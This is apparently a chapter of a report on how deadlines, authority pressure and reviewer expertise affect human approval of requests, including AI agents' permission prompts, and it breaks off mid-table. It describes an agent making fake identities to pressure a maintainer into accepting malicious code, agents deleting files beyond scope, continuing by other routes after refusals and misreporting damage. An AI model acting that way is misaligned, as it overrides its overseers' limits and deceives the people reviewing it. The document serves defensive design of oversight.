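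The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who wants to reject an application has to find and explain a reason, often by searching earlier patents and publications. The most time-consuming ground for rejection is obviousness, for which the examiner may have to show that combining several earlier documents would have been obvious to a specialist. Granting a patent requires essentially no justification. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject is therefore supposed to grant the patent.

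The Patent Office gives examiners a set number of hours per application and enforces it through a production quota, which it checks every two weeks and at the end of each quarter. An examiner can still spend longer on one application by spending less time on another. The allotted hours depend on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts them by roughly 10% to 15%, and an examiner at the highest grade in the study gets about half the hours of one at the lowest.

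| Pay grade | Hours for compound tools | Hours for artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
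| GS-13, partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

The increases are in percentage points, and examiners granted 68% of all applications in the sample. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with themselves at other grades, so permanent differences in leniency between examiners can't explain the pattern. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so senior examiners don't simply receive better ones.

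Besides reducing hours, the last two promotions in the table let examiners sign off on more of their own work, and having less supervision could make them more lenient. But the grant rate also rose at the earlier promotions, which didn't bring that change. Higher pay is an unlikely explanation, because examiners also receive raises within a grade, and their grant rates eventually fell as they spent longer in it. By their ninth year at GS-14, examiners' grant rates were more than 5 points lower than when they reached that grade. Examiners seem to get better at finding grounds for rejection until a promotion takes away some of the time they need to find them.

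A higher grant rate alone doesn't show that the additional patents were bad. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average, which is close to this reference's standard for a bad approval. To test whether quality fell, they looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar requirements but spend more on each application. Of the US patents in this group, 44.2% were allowed by both foreign offices. After promotions that cut the time examiners had for each application, the patents they granted were less likely to be allowed abroad. These examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer obviousness rejections.

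The estimates that separate promotion from experience rely on examiners who stayed at a grade for some time. Most examiners at the lower grades move up within a year, so the result may not hold for those who rise fastest. The trade press has also criticised the researchers' proposal to give examiners more time. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) quotes the objection that it is irrational to expect "perfection for $10,000 to $20,000" when the process for challenging patents is "rigged". This objection concerns what more time could achieve and how others later judge patents, but it doesn't explain why the same examiner grants more patents after losing hours.

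### Time limits and reliance on AI advice

Patent examiners who are rushed don't have enough time to find reasons for refusing an application. When software also recommends an answer, a deadline might make reviewers rely more on the recommendation, but experiments on this have had conflicting results.

For *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first without AI and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a type of DNA test.

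In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI advice (about 7%), the participant had been right alone but then gave a wrong answer in line with the AI's mistake. This was equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But time pressure seemed to make the errors larger. They missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 points without it.

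There were only 38 errors, which varied widely in size, and the researchers reported these figures without a statistical test. The 7% also understates how often wrong advice misled people who had been right, because the 560 estimates include images on which the AI was correct. But some participants might have crossed the 25% line on a second attempt even without advice, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how many would have.

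Across all the images, the advice made estimates more accurate and seemed to reduce the effect of hurrying. The average error rose from 13.6 points with unlimited time to 15.3 with the countdown when participants had no advice, and from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had it. Participants also gave the AI's estimate more weight when rushed. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), the average weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

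An approval prompt has only two answers, so an 8-point error has no direct equivalent there. The extra weight given to the machine's answer is more relevant, since it could lead a reviewer to approve a borderline command. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from a backlog of cases, and a countdown may not reproduce its effects.

In two other experiments, having more time had opposite effects on reliance on AI. Mastrianni and colleagues describe one by Rastogi and colleagues, who showed people an AI prediction at the start of each task. Participants with more time were more likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation after people had made a first decision, and those with more time were more likely to accept it.

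The order of events can explain the difference. People in a hurry tend to stay with whichever answer came first, the machine's or their own. In an approval loop, the proposed action almost always comes first, so Rastogi's result is more relevant, and a deadline probably makes reviewers more likely to accept the proposal.

Order can't explain every conflict. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied more on automation under time constraints and another in which they relied on it less when time was critical. The effort of using the advice may matter, since a rushed person has a reason to follow a one-word recommendation that saves time but may not read advice that takes a minute to interpret. The participants also differed. Those in the Rastogi and Cao experiments were not experts in their tasks, which included predicting students' performance and estimating counts.

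Relying on advice when time is short can also be sensible. Mastrianni and colleagues had 35 medical providers decide under time limits whether 12 simulated trauma patients needed life-saving treatment. The providers made more correct decisions with a display that combined patient information and AI recommendations than with no AI support, even though some recommendations were wrong. All the decisions had time limits, so the experiment doesn't show whether the providers would have relied on the AI less if they had had more time.

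### Developers with a delivery date

Few coding agents set a time limit on permission prompts, but developers still work to deadlines. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something: "I'm not going to read anything." The developer would let the agent generate the code, test it afterwards and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish a task.

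Coding agents can display a running account of their reasoning, which developers can use to monitor the agents' work. In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skipped this account or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or information overload. The question combined the three causes, so the figure doesn't show how much time pressure contributed.

Of the respondents, 33.6% said they skimmed permission requests and 20.6% said they approved them by default, but 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Hurried developers may therefore save their attention for actions that look dangerous, which works only if the prompt reveals the danger. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they probably overstated how careful they were. While 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7%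 said they read the requests carefully.

Time pressure can also lead people to review an action after it happens instead of before. Over half of respondents (52.3%) checked the result after the agent had finished. That may be reasonable for code that a developer can test and revert, but it can't stop an agent from deleting a database. Longer time limits on the prompt wouldn't help the developer with three hours to deliver. The organisation would have to move the delivery date or have someone who isn't working to that deadline review irreversible actions.

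### Design choices

#### Setting aside time for each kind of case

The Patent Office gives examiners more time for some subjects than others. A GS-7 examiner gets 45.1 hours for an application on artificial intelligence and 19.7 for one on compound tools. An organisation can do the same on a smaller scale by timing a few unhurried checks of each kind of request and setting aside that much time. It should also count the time needed to write up a rejection, because a budget based only on approvals would be too short for the cases that matter most. The patent results suggest that organisations should not halve the time for experienced reviewers on the assumption that they no longer need it.

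Requests also have to arrive early enough to be checked. If checking a new bank account takes 9 minutes, the payments office can require invoices with new account details to arrive an hour before the bank's cut-off and hold later ones until the next day.

Software could also enforce a minimum time by keeping the approve button inactive for, say, 30 seconds. At 120 requests a day, this would take up 60 of the 300 available minutes, and the reviewer could spend that time looking at something else. A forced delay is easier to justify for the few requests that could do irreversible harm.

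A better use of the delay is to have reviewers commit to a provisional answer before they see a machine's recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues report that this can reduce acceptance of AI advice, both right and wrong, and that users find such systems less useful. In an approval loop, the reviewer has to see the proposed action, but the software can hide a label such as "low risk" until the reviewer has given a first answer.

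#### Separate queues for urgent cases

When urgent and ordinary requests share a queue, a reviewer has to keep deciding which to take next, and pressure from the urgent ones can shorten the checks on the rest. A separate queue for urgent requests, with its own reviewing time, prevents this. If the reviewer sets aside 60 of the day's 300 reviewing minutes and each urgent check takes 4 minutes, they can check 15 urgent requests a day. Any further urgent requests should go to another reviewer so that they don't take time from the ordinary queue.

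The urgent queue works only if most requests stay out of it. If requesters can freely mark anything as urgent, they soon will, and the urgent queue will become the ordinary queue with shorter deadlines. The form can require them to state what will happen if the decision waits until tomorrow. "The supplier will stop deliveries" is a reason for speed, while "the project is behind schedule" usually isn't. Reviewers should start urgent cases sooner but spend as long on them as on any other request of the same kind.

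#### What happens when the clock runs out

Every deadline needs a rule for requests that nobody has decided in time. The system can approve them, reject them or pass them to another reviewer. The patent system comes close to automatic approval, because an examiner who hasn't found a reason to reject an application has to grant the patent.

Suppose 200 payment requests run out of time each month, and 4 of them should be rejected. Approving a bad request loses $5,000. Blocking a good one costs $40 in late fees and staff time. Sending a request to a second reviewer costs $15 for the reviewer's time and the delay. The second reviewer catches 80% of the bad requests and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones.

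| Rule | Loss from bad payments | Cost of blocking good payments | Cost of passing requests on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 4 × $5,000 = $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Reject | $0 | 196 × $40 = $7,840 | $0 | $7,840 |
| Pass on | 0.8 × $5,000 = $4,000 | 3.92 × $40 = $157 | 200 × $15 = $3,000 | $7,157 |

With these numbers, automatic approval causes by far the largest losses, though it would cause smaller losses than automatic rejection if only one of the 200 requests were bad. The share of bad requests may be higher among those that time out than in the full queue, because reviewers tend to put off cases that bother them. Automatic approval also makes it easier to get a bad request approved by submitting it just before the reviewer goes home.

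Passing timed-out requests to a second reviewer is slightly cheaper than rejecting them automatically, but only because this reviewer catches most of the bad ones. If the reviewer caught less than about 77% of them, automatic rejection would cost less. If the reviewer caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, passing requests on would cost $20,437, which is more than approving everything would cost. A request that times out therefore has to go to someone with time to check it, not to a colleague with the same backlog.

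Automatic rejection is the wrong rule where waiting does harm. If an agent asks to restart a failed hospital system, blocking the request prolongs the failure. The word "reject" can also mislead. When an insurer's doctor doesn't sign a refusal in time, rejecting the draft stops the refusal letter, but the patient still has no decision on the treatment. Whoever writes the rule should state what happens to the patient or the payment as well as to the request.

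The log should record timeouts separately from reviewers' rejections. Suppose 200 requests, including four bad payments, timed out and the system rejected them automatically. If the log credited those rejections to the reviewer, the reviewer would appear to have caught all four bad payments without reading any of the requests.

#### Making rejection as easy as approval

Suppose a reviewer needs 4 minutes to check a request and another 6 to write up a rejection. Those 6 minutes are enough for one and a half more approvals, so a reviewer whose manager counts decisions per day can score higher by approving more. Even a careful, hardworking reviewer can notice this. In the 2026 opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola argues that time scarcity and productivity targets encourage officials to accept a machine's output routinely, especially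 when the burden of questioning it seems to outweigh the benefit of checking.

The simplest remedy is to put both buttons side by side and let the reviewer reject with one click, choosing from a short list of reasons such as "account not verified" or "outside the task". The reviewer can write a longer explanation after the deadline. For high-stakes requests, the system can also prompt the reviewer for a reason to approve, such as which phone number the clerk called. This makes approval harder rather than making rejection easier, so it is better kept to a few cases. Managers who set targets should count minutes spent reviewing, or give more credit for a rejection, so that reviewers don't fall behind when they reject requests.

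Reviewers also need a way to say that they don't know yet. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", a clerk who has a doubt but no proof has to either reject the request without support or approve it despite the doubt. A third button could let the clerk hold the request and ask the requester for the missing document, provided that the deadline stops until the requester answers.

Some of a reviewer's work comes after the rejection. Patent applicants can amend a rejected claim or dispute the decision, and the examiner then has to respond. Frakes and Wasserman note that a vague rejection makes this more likely and so takes more time later. Coding agents can also keep trying after a refusal. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the developer couldn't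 tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. A developer could then reject every attempt that needs the password file with one decision, instead of refusing each new version until it is easier to say yes.

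## Protecting the reviewer from authority pressure

A reviewer with enough time can find a problem and still approve the request because of who wants it approved. Suppose a payment clerk notices that an invoice has no purchase order. If the finance director wants it paid today, refusing means annoying someone who influences promotions. A fraudster writing in the director's name can create the same worry, because the clerk sees the same message. If an AI system reports that it has matched the invoice to a valid order, the clerk may assume they overlooked something.

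Authority can sway the clerk through fear of punishment, through the belief that the person giving the order will answer for the result, and through doubt about their own judgment. A simple model shows how these combine. Let *p* be the clerk's estimate of the chance that the request is bad, *B* the blame they expect for approving a bad request, and *R* the trouble they expect for refusing a good one. A clerk who considered only their own interests would refuse when

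p × B > (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p > R ÷ (R + B)

If *B* and *R* are equal, the clerk refuses whenever the request seems more likely to be bad than good. Now suppose the director's involvement doubles the trouble for refusing and halves the blame for approving. The threshold rises to 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 80%. A clerk who is 85% sure the request is bad still refuses, but if a confident reply lowers that to 70%, the clerk pays. But at the earlier costs of $5,000 for a bad payment and $40 for blocking a good one, the company gains from a refusal whenever the chance of a bad payment exceeds 40 ÷ 5,040, or about 0.8%.

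### Nurses who took orders by telephone

The model assumes the reviewer has noticed the problem, but a hospital experiment suggests that people sometimes don't look. In 1966, Hofling and colleagues had a researcher telephone 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department and told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. None of the nurses had met Dr Smith, hospital rules forbade medication on a telephone order, and the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

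According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, which was a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them. At another hospital, 33 nurses and student nurses read about the same situation, and 31 said they would refuse. This second group was mostly students and had no impatient doctor on the line, so the comparison can't measure exactly how much the call affected the nurses' decisions. But it suggests that most of the nurses who complied made the equivalent of a bad approval, because similar people with time to think expected to refuse.

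In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they hadn't noticed the dose was too high. The others assumed a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. Encouraging nurses to speak up might have helped those who saw the dose and had doubts, but not those who never compared the order with the label.

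Rank and Jacobson got a very different result in 1977. They telephoned 18 nurses using the name of a physician the nurses knew, ordered an overdose of the familiar drug Valium, and let the nurses consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give it. Since the caller's name, the drug and the chance to consult all differed from Hofling's study, nobody can tell which difference mattered most. Both samples were also small. Still, a nurse who knows what a drug does has a reason to refuse, and a colleague can confirm that the reason is sound.

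More recent simulations fall between these results. Delaloye and colleagues (2020) had an actor playing a senior physician give 48 paediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order when the actor behaved more hierarchically and when members challenged each other poorly. In a 2022 simulation by Violato and colleagues, 38 of 59 students directly challenged a senior anaesthetist who persisted with a failing procedure. Simply Psychology describes both studies.

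Other research on nurses describes the fear and the passing of responsibility more directly. *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, a review of earlier studies, reports that newly qualified nurses felt obliged to follow established practices, some of them unsafe, for fear of "rocking the boat". *Nurses and subordination* reports interviews with 15 former mental nurses about giving aversion therapy to patients for what doctors then called sexual deviations. Most had seen their job as carrying out orders without question, and one recalled that the reasons were for the doctor to know. They were recalling a far more rigid hierarchy, but a clerk who says that the director has already agreed shows a similar attitude.

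### Superiors who want a signature

Auditors face similar pressure when a manager wants to finish an engagement on time. In a 2001 experiment, Lord and DeZoort gave auditors a written case with a materially misstated account balance, meaning an error large enough to matter to people relying on the accounts. Pressure from a superior made the auditors significantly more willing to sign off on the balance. Because the case was written, they might act differently with a real manager waiting. Responses from Hofling's questionnaire group suggest that people may underestimate how far they would comply.

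Such pressure can arise from the way an organisation sets up the reviewer's job, as it can at Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees do part of the certification of Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, and their colleagues have delivery schedules to meet. An employee who finds that a system doesn't comply therefore has to tell their own employer to spend more time and money on it.

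The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated this arrangement after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Its final report, published in September 2020, cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the certification employees who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

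The survey measured what employees perceived, so it can't show how many bad approvals the pressure caused, or whether the pressure caused any particular decision about the 737 MAX. Employees who felt pressured may also have been more likely to respond. But for anyone running an approval loop, the 29% means that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that reviewers are free to refuse.

Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that prohibits supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with these employees' certification work. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the same law reported that Boeing had reorganised the certification unit, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. Some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and about whom to furlough first. A manager who influences an employee's pay can pressure them to approve a design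 without ordering them to do so.

### Impostors

Hofling's Dr Smith was an impostor, and the nurses could not tell from his voice. Fraudsters use the same approach on people who make payments, for example by writing in the chief executive's name to ask for an urgent and confidential transfer. The urgency discourages checking, and the confidentiality gives the clerk a reason not to consult a colleague, an option that Rank and Jacobson's nurses had.

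The FBI counts such cases under business email compromise. In 2024, its Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 21,442 of these complaints, with losses of about $2.77 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. The category also covers fraudsters who pose as suppliers or take over a real email account, so only part of the total involves fake executives. The figures also leave out cases that victims didn't report.

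Seeing a superior's face on a video call no longer proves that a request came from them. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to fraudsters. The employee had been suspicious of a message supposedly from the chief financial officer, but then joined a video call that seemed to confirm it. The fraudsters controlled the call as well as the message, and had used AI to generate the images and voices of the officer and other colleagues.

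### AI systems that seem to know better

An AI system influences a reviewer mainly because the reviewer believes it knows more than they do, since it can't fire them or deny them a promotion. This overlaps with automation bias, but recent experiments have looked at features that make people defer more to a machine's advice, such as agreement among several systems or a fluent explanation.

#### Several advisers that agree

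Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people in Japan to make predictions about real cases from old datasets. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Each participant judged 50 cases, answering first alone and then again after seeing advice from one, three or five simulated AI advisers. Each adviser was right 70% of the time and gave a short explanation.

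With three advisers, participants who disagreed with the majority changed their answers far more often when the panel was unanimous. They also gave up correct answers more often.

| Prediction | Switched to the panel's answer, 3–0 | Switched to the panel's answer, 2–1 | Kept a correct answer against a wrong panel, 3–0 | Kept a correct answer against a wrong panel, 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
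| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

With five advisers, a single dissenter lowered the switching rate from 67% to 38% for reoffending and from 65% to 42% for dating. For income, it fell from 88% to 74%, but that difference wasn't statistically clear. Dissent also made people less likely to accept good advice. In the income task with three advisers, participants accepted a correct majority answer 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46% when it was split.

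Following a unanimous panel can be reasonable. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.3³ = 2.7%. A unanimous answer is then right 34.3 ÷ 37.0 = 93% of the time. But if the three are copies that always give the same answer, the figure stays at 70%. The experiment's advisers were all built from the same training data, so they were somewhere in between. A reviewer who reads that three AI agents have checked a command needs to know whether they are different systems working from separate information.

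Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's main study barely noticed any pressure from the AI, with group averages for how pushy it felt between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Adding faces, names and a conversational tone did not measurably change how often people followed the advice. An organisation that only asks reviewers whether they feel pressured by its AI tools could therefore miss much of the tools' influence.

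#### Persuasive explanations

Coding agents usually describe and justify the actions they want to take, and a well-written justification could make a bad request look sound. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested how explanations affect the decisions of 320 people, who predicted either someone's income or whether a student would pass a course. One group saw only an AI prediction, while the others also saw an explanation written by a language model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

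The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy didn't differ measurably between the groups. Reliance rose most clearly with the neutral explanation and seemed to fall when the language became extreme. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling good predictions from bad ones, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

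Participants learned the right answer after every decision, which reviewers rarely do. The explanations also supported the AI's actual predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to explanations designed to deceive them. But it suggests that banning exaggerated language from approval prompts would achieve little, since a paragraph in measured language was enough to increase reliance.

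#### An agent with false identities

An incident in July 2026 involved both an AI system and impersonation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet that affected real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

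In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. The code needed approval from a maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. The agent created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer recognised the danger and refused. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's replies: "I don't think your warning is fair".

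SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes a student who spotted the problem and warned the maintainer, but began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts disagreed with him. He didn't know that an AI agent was behind both accounts, so he couldn't tell that their objections should count as only one. He then examined the code again and confirmed that he had been right. This check was useful because it didn't depend on anything the accounts said.

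This single incident became known because reviewers caught it, so it can't show how often such attempts succeed. AISI had also deliberately given the agent internet access and, according to SC Media, had switched off safeguards against misuse, so the conditions differed from ordinary use of a coding agent.

### Safeguards

#### Independent reporting lines

The most direct way to reduce a reviewer's fear of a superior is to give someone other than the requester control over the reviewer's pay, promotion and workload. A payment clerk who approves the sales department's expenses shouldn't report to the head of sales. The panel's findings on Boeing show why this separation must also cover less visible decisions, such as who is laid off first.

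US bank regulators described a fuller version of this idea in guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It concerned the models that banks use to estimate things such as credit losses. The guidance called for "effective challenge", by which it meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. This depended on three conditions:

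- Incentives: the challengers are separate from the model's developers, and pay and company culture reward them for finding problems.
- Competence: they have the technical knowledge to analyse and criticise the model.
- Influence: they have enough authority, standing and support from senior management for the bank to act on what they find.

An approval loop can fail if the reviewer lacks knowledge, authority or independence from the requester. A junior engineer may understand why a database change is dangerous but lack the standing to stop it. A vice-president may be able to stop the change without knowing enough to see the danger, and a contractor with both the knowledge and the standing may depend on the requester for the next contract. Separating reviewers from requesters means that reviewers know less about the project. The organisation can compensate by requiring the requester to supply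 documents, while keeping the reviewer's manager outside the project.

#### Confirmation through a second channel

A convincing impostor can fool even an independent clerk, so the clerk needs to confirm the request through a channel that the requester didn't choose. If the director appears to request a transfer by email, the clerk calls the number in the staff directory, because replying to the email or calling a number in it would only reach the sender. The video call at Arup failed as confirmation because the requester had chosen the channel.

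A fixed rule for when to call works better than leaving the decision to the clerk, because calling a director on suspicion can look like an accusation. If the clerk has to call about every new bank account and every transfer above $10,000, a call doesn't suggest that the clerk suspects the director. Senior staff have to accept that the rule applies to them too, because one director who complains about being called can teach the whole office to stop calling.

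Confirming a request establishes who made it, but a real director can still ask for something improper. With an AI agent, identity is seldom the main question. Reviewers can do an equivalent check by looking at evidence the agent didn't write, such as a list from separate software of the files a command would delete.

#### A second reviewer who decides separately

For high-stakes requests, an organisation can require two approvals. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of the bad requests and their mistakes are unrelated. The second catches 60% of the 40% that the first misses, so together they catch 60 + 24 = 84%. If seeing the first approval leads the second reviewer to approve half of the bad requests they would otherwise have caught, the total falls to 60 + 12 = 72%. The software should therefore hide the first decision until the second reviewer has decided.

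Requiring two approvals also leads to more wrongful rejections. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of good requests, together they reject 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. A second review also doubles the reviewing time, which can make the checks worse. *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* reports that nurses usually verified doctors' orders, often in pairs, but sometimes skipped verification on busy wards and followed routine instead.

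The 84% figure holds only if nothing affects both reviewers at once. If the same director can punish both, they may both approve a bad request to avoid punishment. The second reviewer should come from a different reporting line, and neither should know who the other is until both have decided. They can then discuss any disagreement. Talking to a colleague may have helped the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study refuse, and waiting to talk until both have decided keeps that benefit without letting one reviewer anchor the other.

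#### Hiding the requester's rank

A clerk should check an invoice the same way whether a director or an assistant submits it. Hiding the requester's name and job title makes this easier. If directors have a higher spending limit, the software can compare the amount with the requester's limit and show the clerk only "within limit" or "over limit".

Hiding the requester's name and rank helps most where reviewers handle requests from many departments. In a small office, the clerk will often recognise the director's project anyway, and the director can walk over to the clerk's desk. Hiding the name creates a risk if nobody else has verified who the requester is, so the software should check identity before removing the name.

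For AI systems, the equivalent of rank is anything on the screen that makes the proposal look authoritative, such as a confidence score, a claim that other models agree or a polished justification. The software can hide these, as it can a "low risk" label, until the reviewer has given a provisional answer. If an explanation contains facts the reviewer needs, such as why the agent wants to delete a folder, the requester should state them as short claims the reviewer can check.

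#### Protected refusal

Reviewers need to be able to refuse without being punished, even when they turn out to be wrong. If only correct refusals are safe, a reviewer who is 60% sure has good reason to keep quiet. Managers can still deal with a reviewer who rejects everything by judging the pattern over many decisions instead of punishing a single honest mistake.

The organisation also has to decide who can overrule a refusal. If the director can tell the clerk to change the answer, the log will show an ordinary approval by the clerk. A better rule keeps the clerk's rejection in the log and requires someone other than the requester to override it, in their own name and with a written reason. This puts responsibility on the person who made the decision. It may also make some superiors reconsider, since it is easier to ask a clerk to "just sign it" than to sign it themselves.

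Reviewers should be able to report pressure without going through their manager. Boeing's survey suggests that many people won't use such a route if they expect reprisals, so an anonymous survey is also useful. It should ask about feelings and about events, such as whether anyone asked the reviewer to change a decision in the past month.

### Finding pressure in the log

Authority pressure leaves a trace if reviewers treat similar requests differently depending on who made them. The comparison has to be between requests of the same kind. The following figures are invented:

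| Kind of request | Requester | Requests | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invoice | Staff | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Routine invoice | Director | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| New bank account, no confirmation call | Staff | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| New bank account, no confirmation call | Director | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| All requests | Staff | 900 | 824 | 92% |
| All requests | Director | 100 | 89 | 89% |

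Clerks approve twice as large a share of unconfirmed bank accounts for directors as for staff. Their overall approval rate is still slightly lower for directors, because half of the directors' requests are of the kind that clerks often reject, compared with one in nine of the staff's. The gap of 40 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 55 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 5 requests from directors instead of 50, it would be hard to conclude anything.

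Even a clear gap may have causes other than pressure, since directors might attach better documents or deal with suppliers the clerks already know. To check, an auditor can have a qualified peer re-review approved requests from both groups with names and titles hidden. If the peer would refuse many more of the directors' requests, the clerks have probably been applying a lower standard to directors.

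When an AI makes the requests, the auditor can compare approval rates for similar actions shown to reviewers with and without an explanation, or with and without a claim that several systems agreed. If the software randomly assigns which version reviewers see, differences between the requests are unlikely to explain a gap in approval rates.

The log should also keep every rejection that later became an approval, along with any new evidence that arrived in between. If a clerk rejects an invoice at 10:00, the director calls at 10:15, and the clerk approves it at 10:20 with no new document, an auditor should ask about the call. The log should link repeated submissions of the same request, since a requester who is refused may try a more compliant reviewer. These records won't reveal pressure that acts before the first decision, such as when a clerk approves everything from one director after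 seeing a colleague punished for refusing.

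## Choosing a reviewer who can judge the case

A reviewer with enough time and nobody to fear can still approve a bad request because they can't tell that it is bad. A payment clerk asked to approve a change to a customer database, for example, could read every line of the command and still not know whether it was safe. Whoever runs the approval loop has to work out what a reviewer must know to judge each kind of request, and who knows it.

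### Three gaps in a reviewer's knowledge

The clerk doesn't know the field, and neither does a dermatologist who signs an insurer's decisions about heart operations. Extra time or a better screen would help them little, because they couldn't interpret the facts. They need long training or, more realistically, to hand the case to a colleague who knows the field. But ignorance of the field doesn't explain every bad approval by lay people. Yan's lay participants often approved actions that went beyond the task, and they didn't need technical training to see that an airport lounge pass wasn't part of it.

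Other reviewers know the field but not how the AI system fails. An experienced programmer looks for the mistakes programmers make, but coding agents also make stranger ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line treats a tilde as shorthand for that directory. In 50 of the reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond it. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. A reviewer who knows this pattern will check the scope of a deletion first. They will also distrust the agent's summary. In the reports that recorded the agent's reaction to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of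 the time.

Even a reviewer who knows both the field and the agent can't judge a request if the screen leaves out a crucial fact. In 31 of the 290 reports, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, the command `cargo build` turns a project's code into a working program, but if an outside component in the project is malicious, it can also read the user's access keys and change their settings. An expert might think to inspect the components, but few people will do that for every build.

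The researchers' remedy is a file system called YoloFS, which lets the command run but keeps its changes separate from the real files. The user then sees a list of what the command added, altered or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. Reading a secret key can't be undone, so YoloFS requires the user's approval before sensitive reads.

The 31 reports don't show how often prompts hide a danger, because people publicise accidents rather than uneventful sessions. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, so a more expert reviewer would have made no difference.

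An organisation can find out which gap it has by showing its best expert some wrongly approved cases on exactly the screen the original reviewer saw. If the expert approves them too, the organisation should fix the screen before looking for better reviewers.

### What experience protects against

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from a machine's mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

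| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
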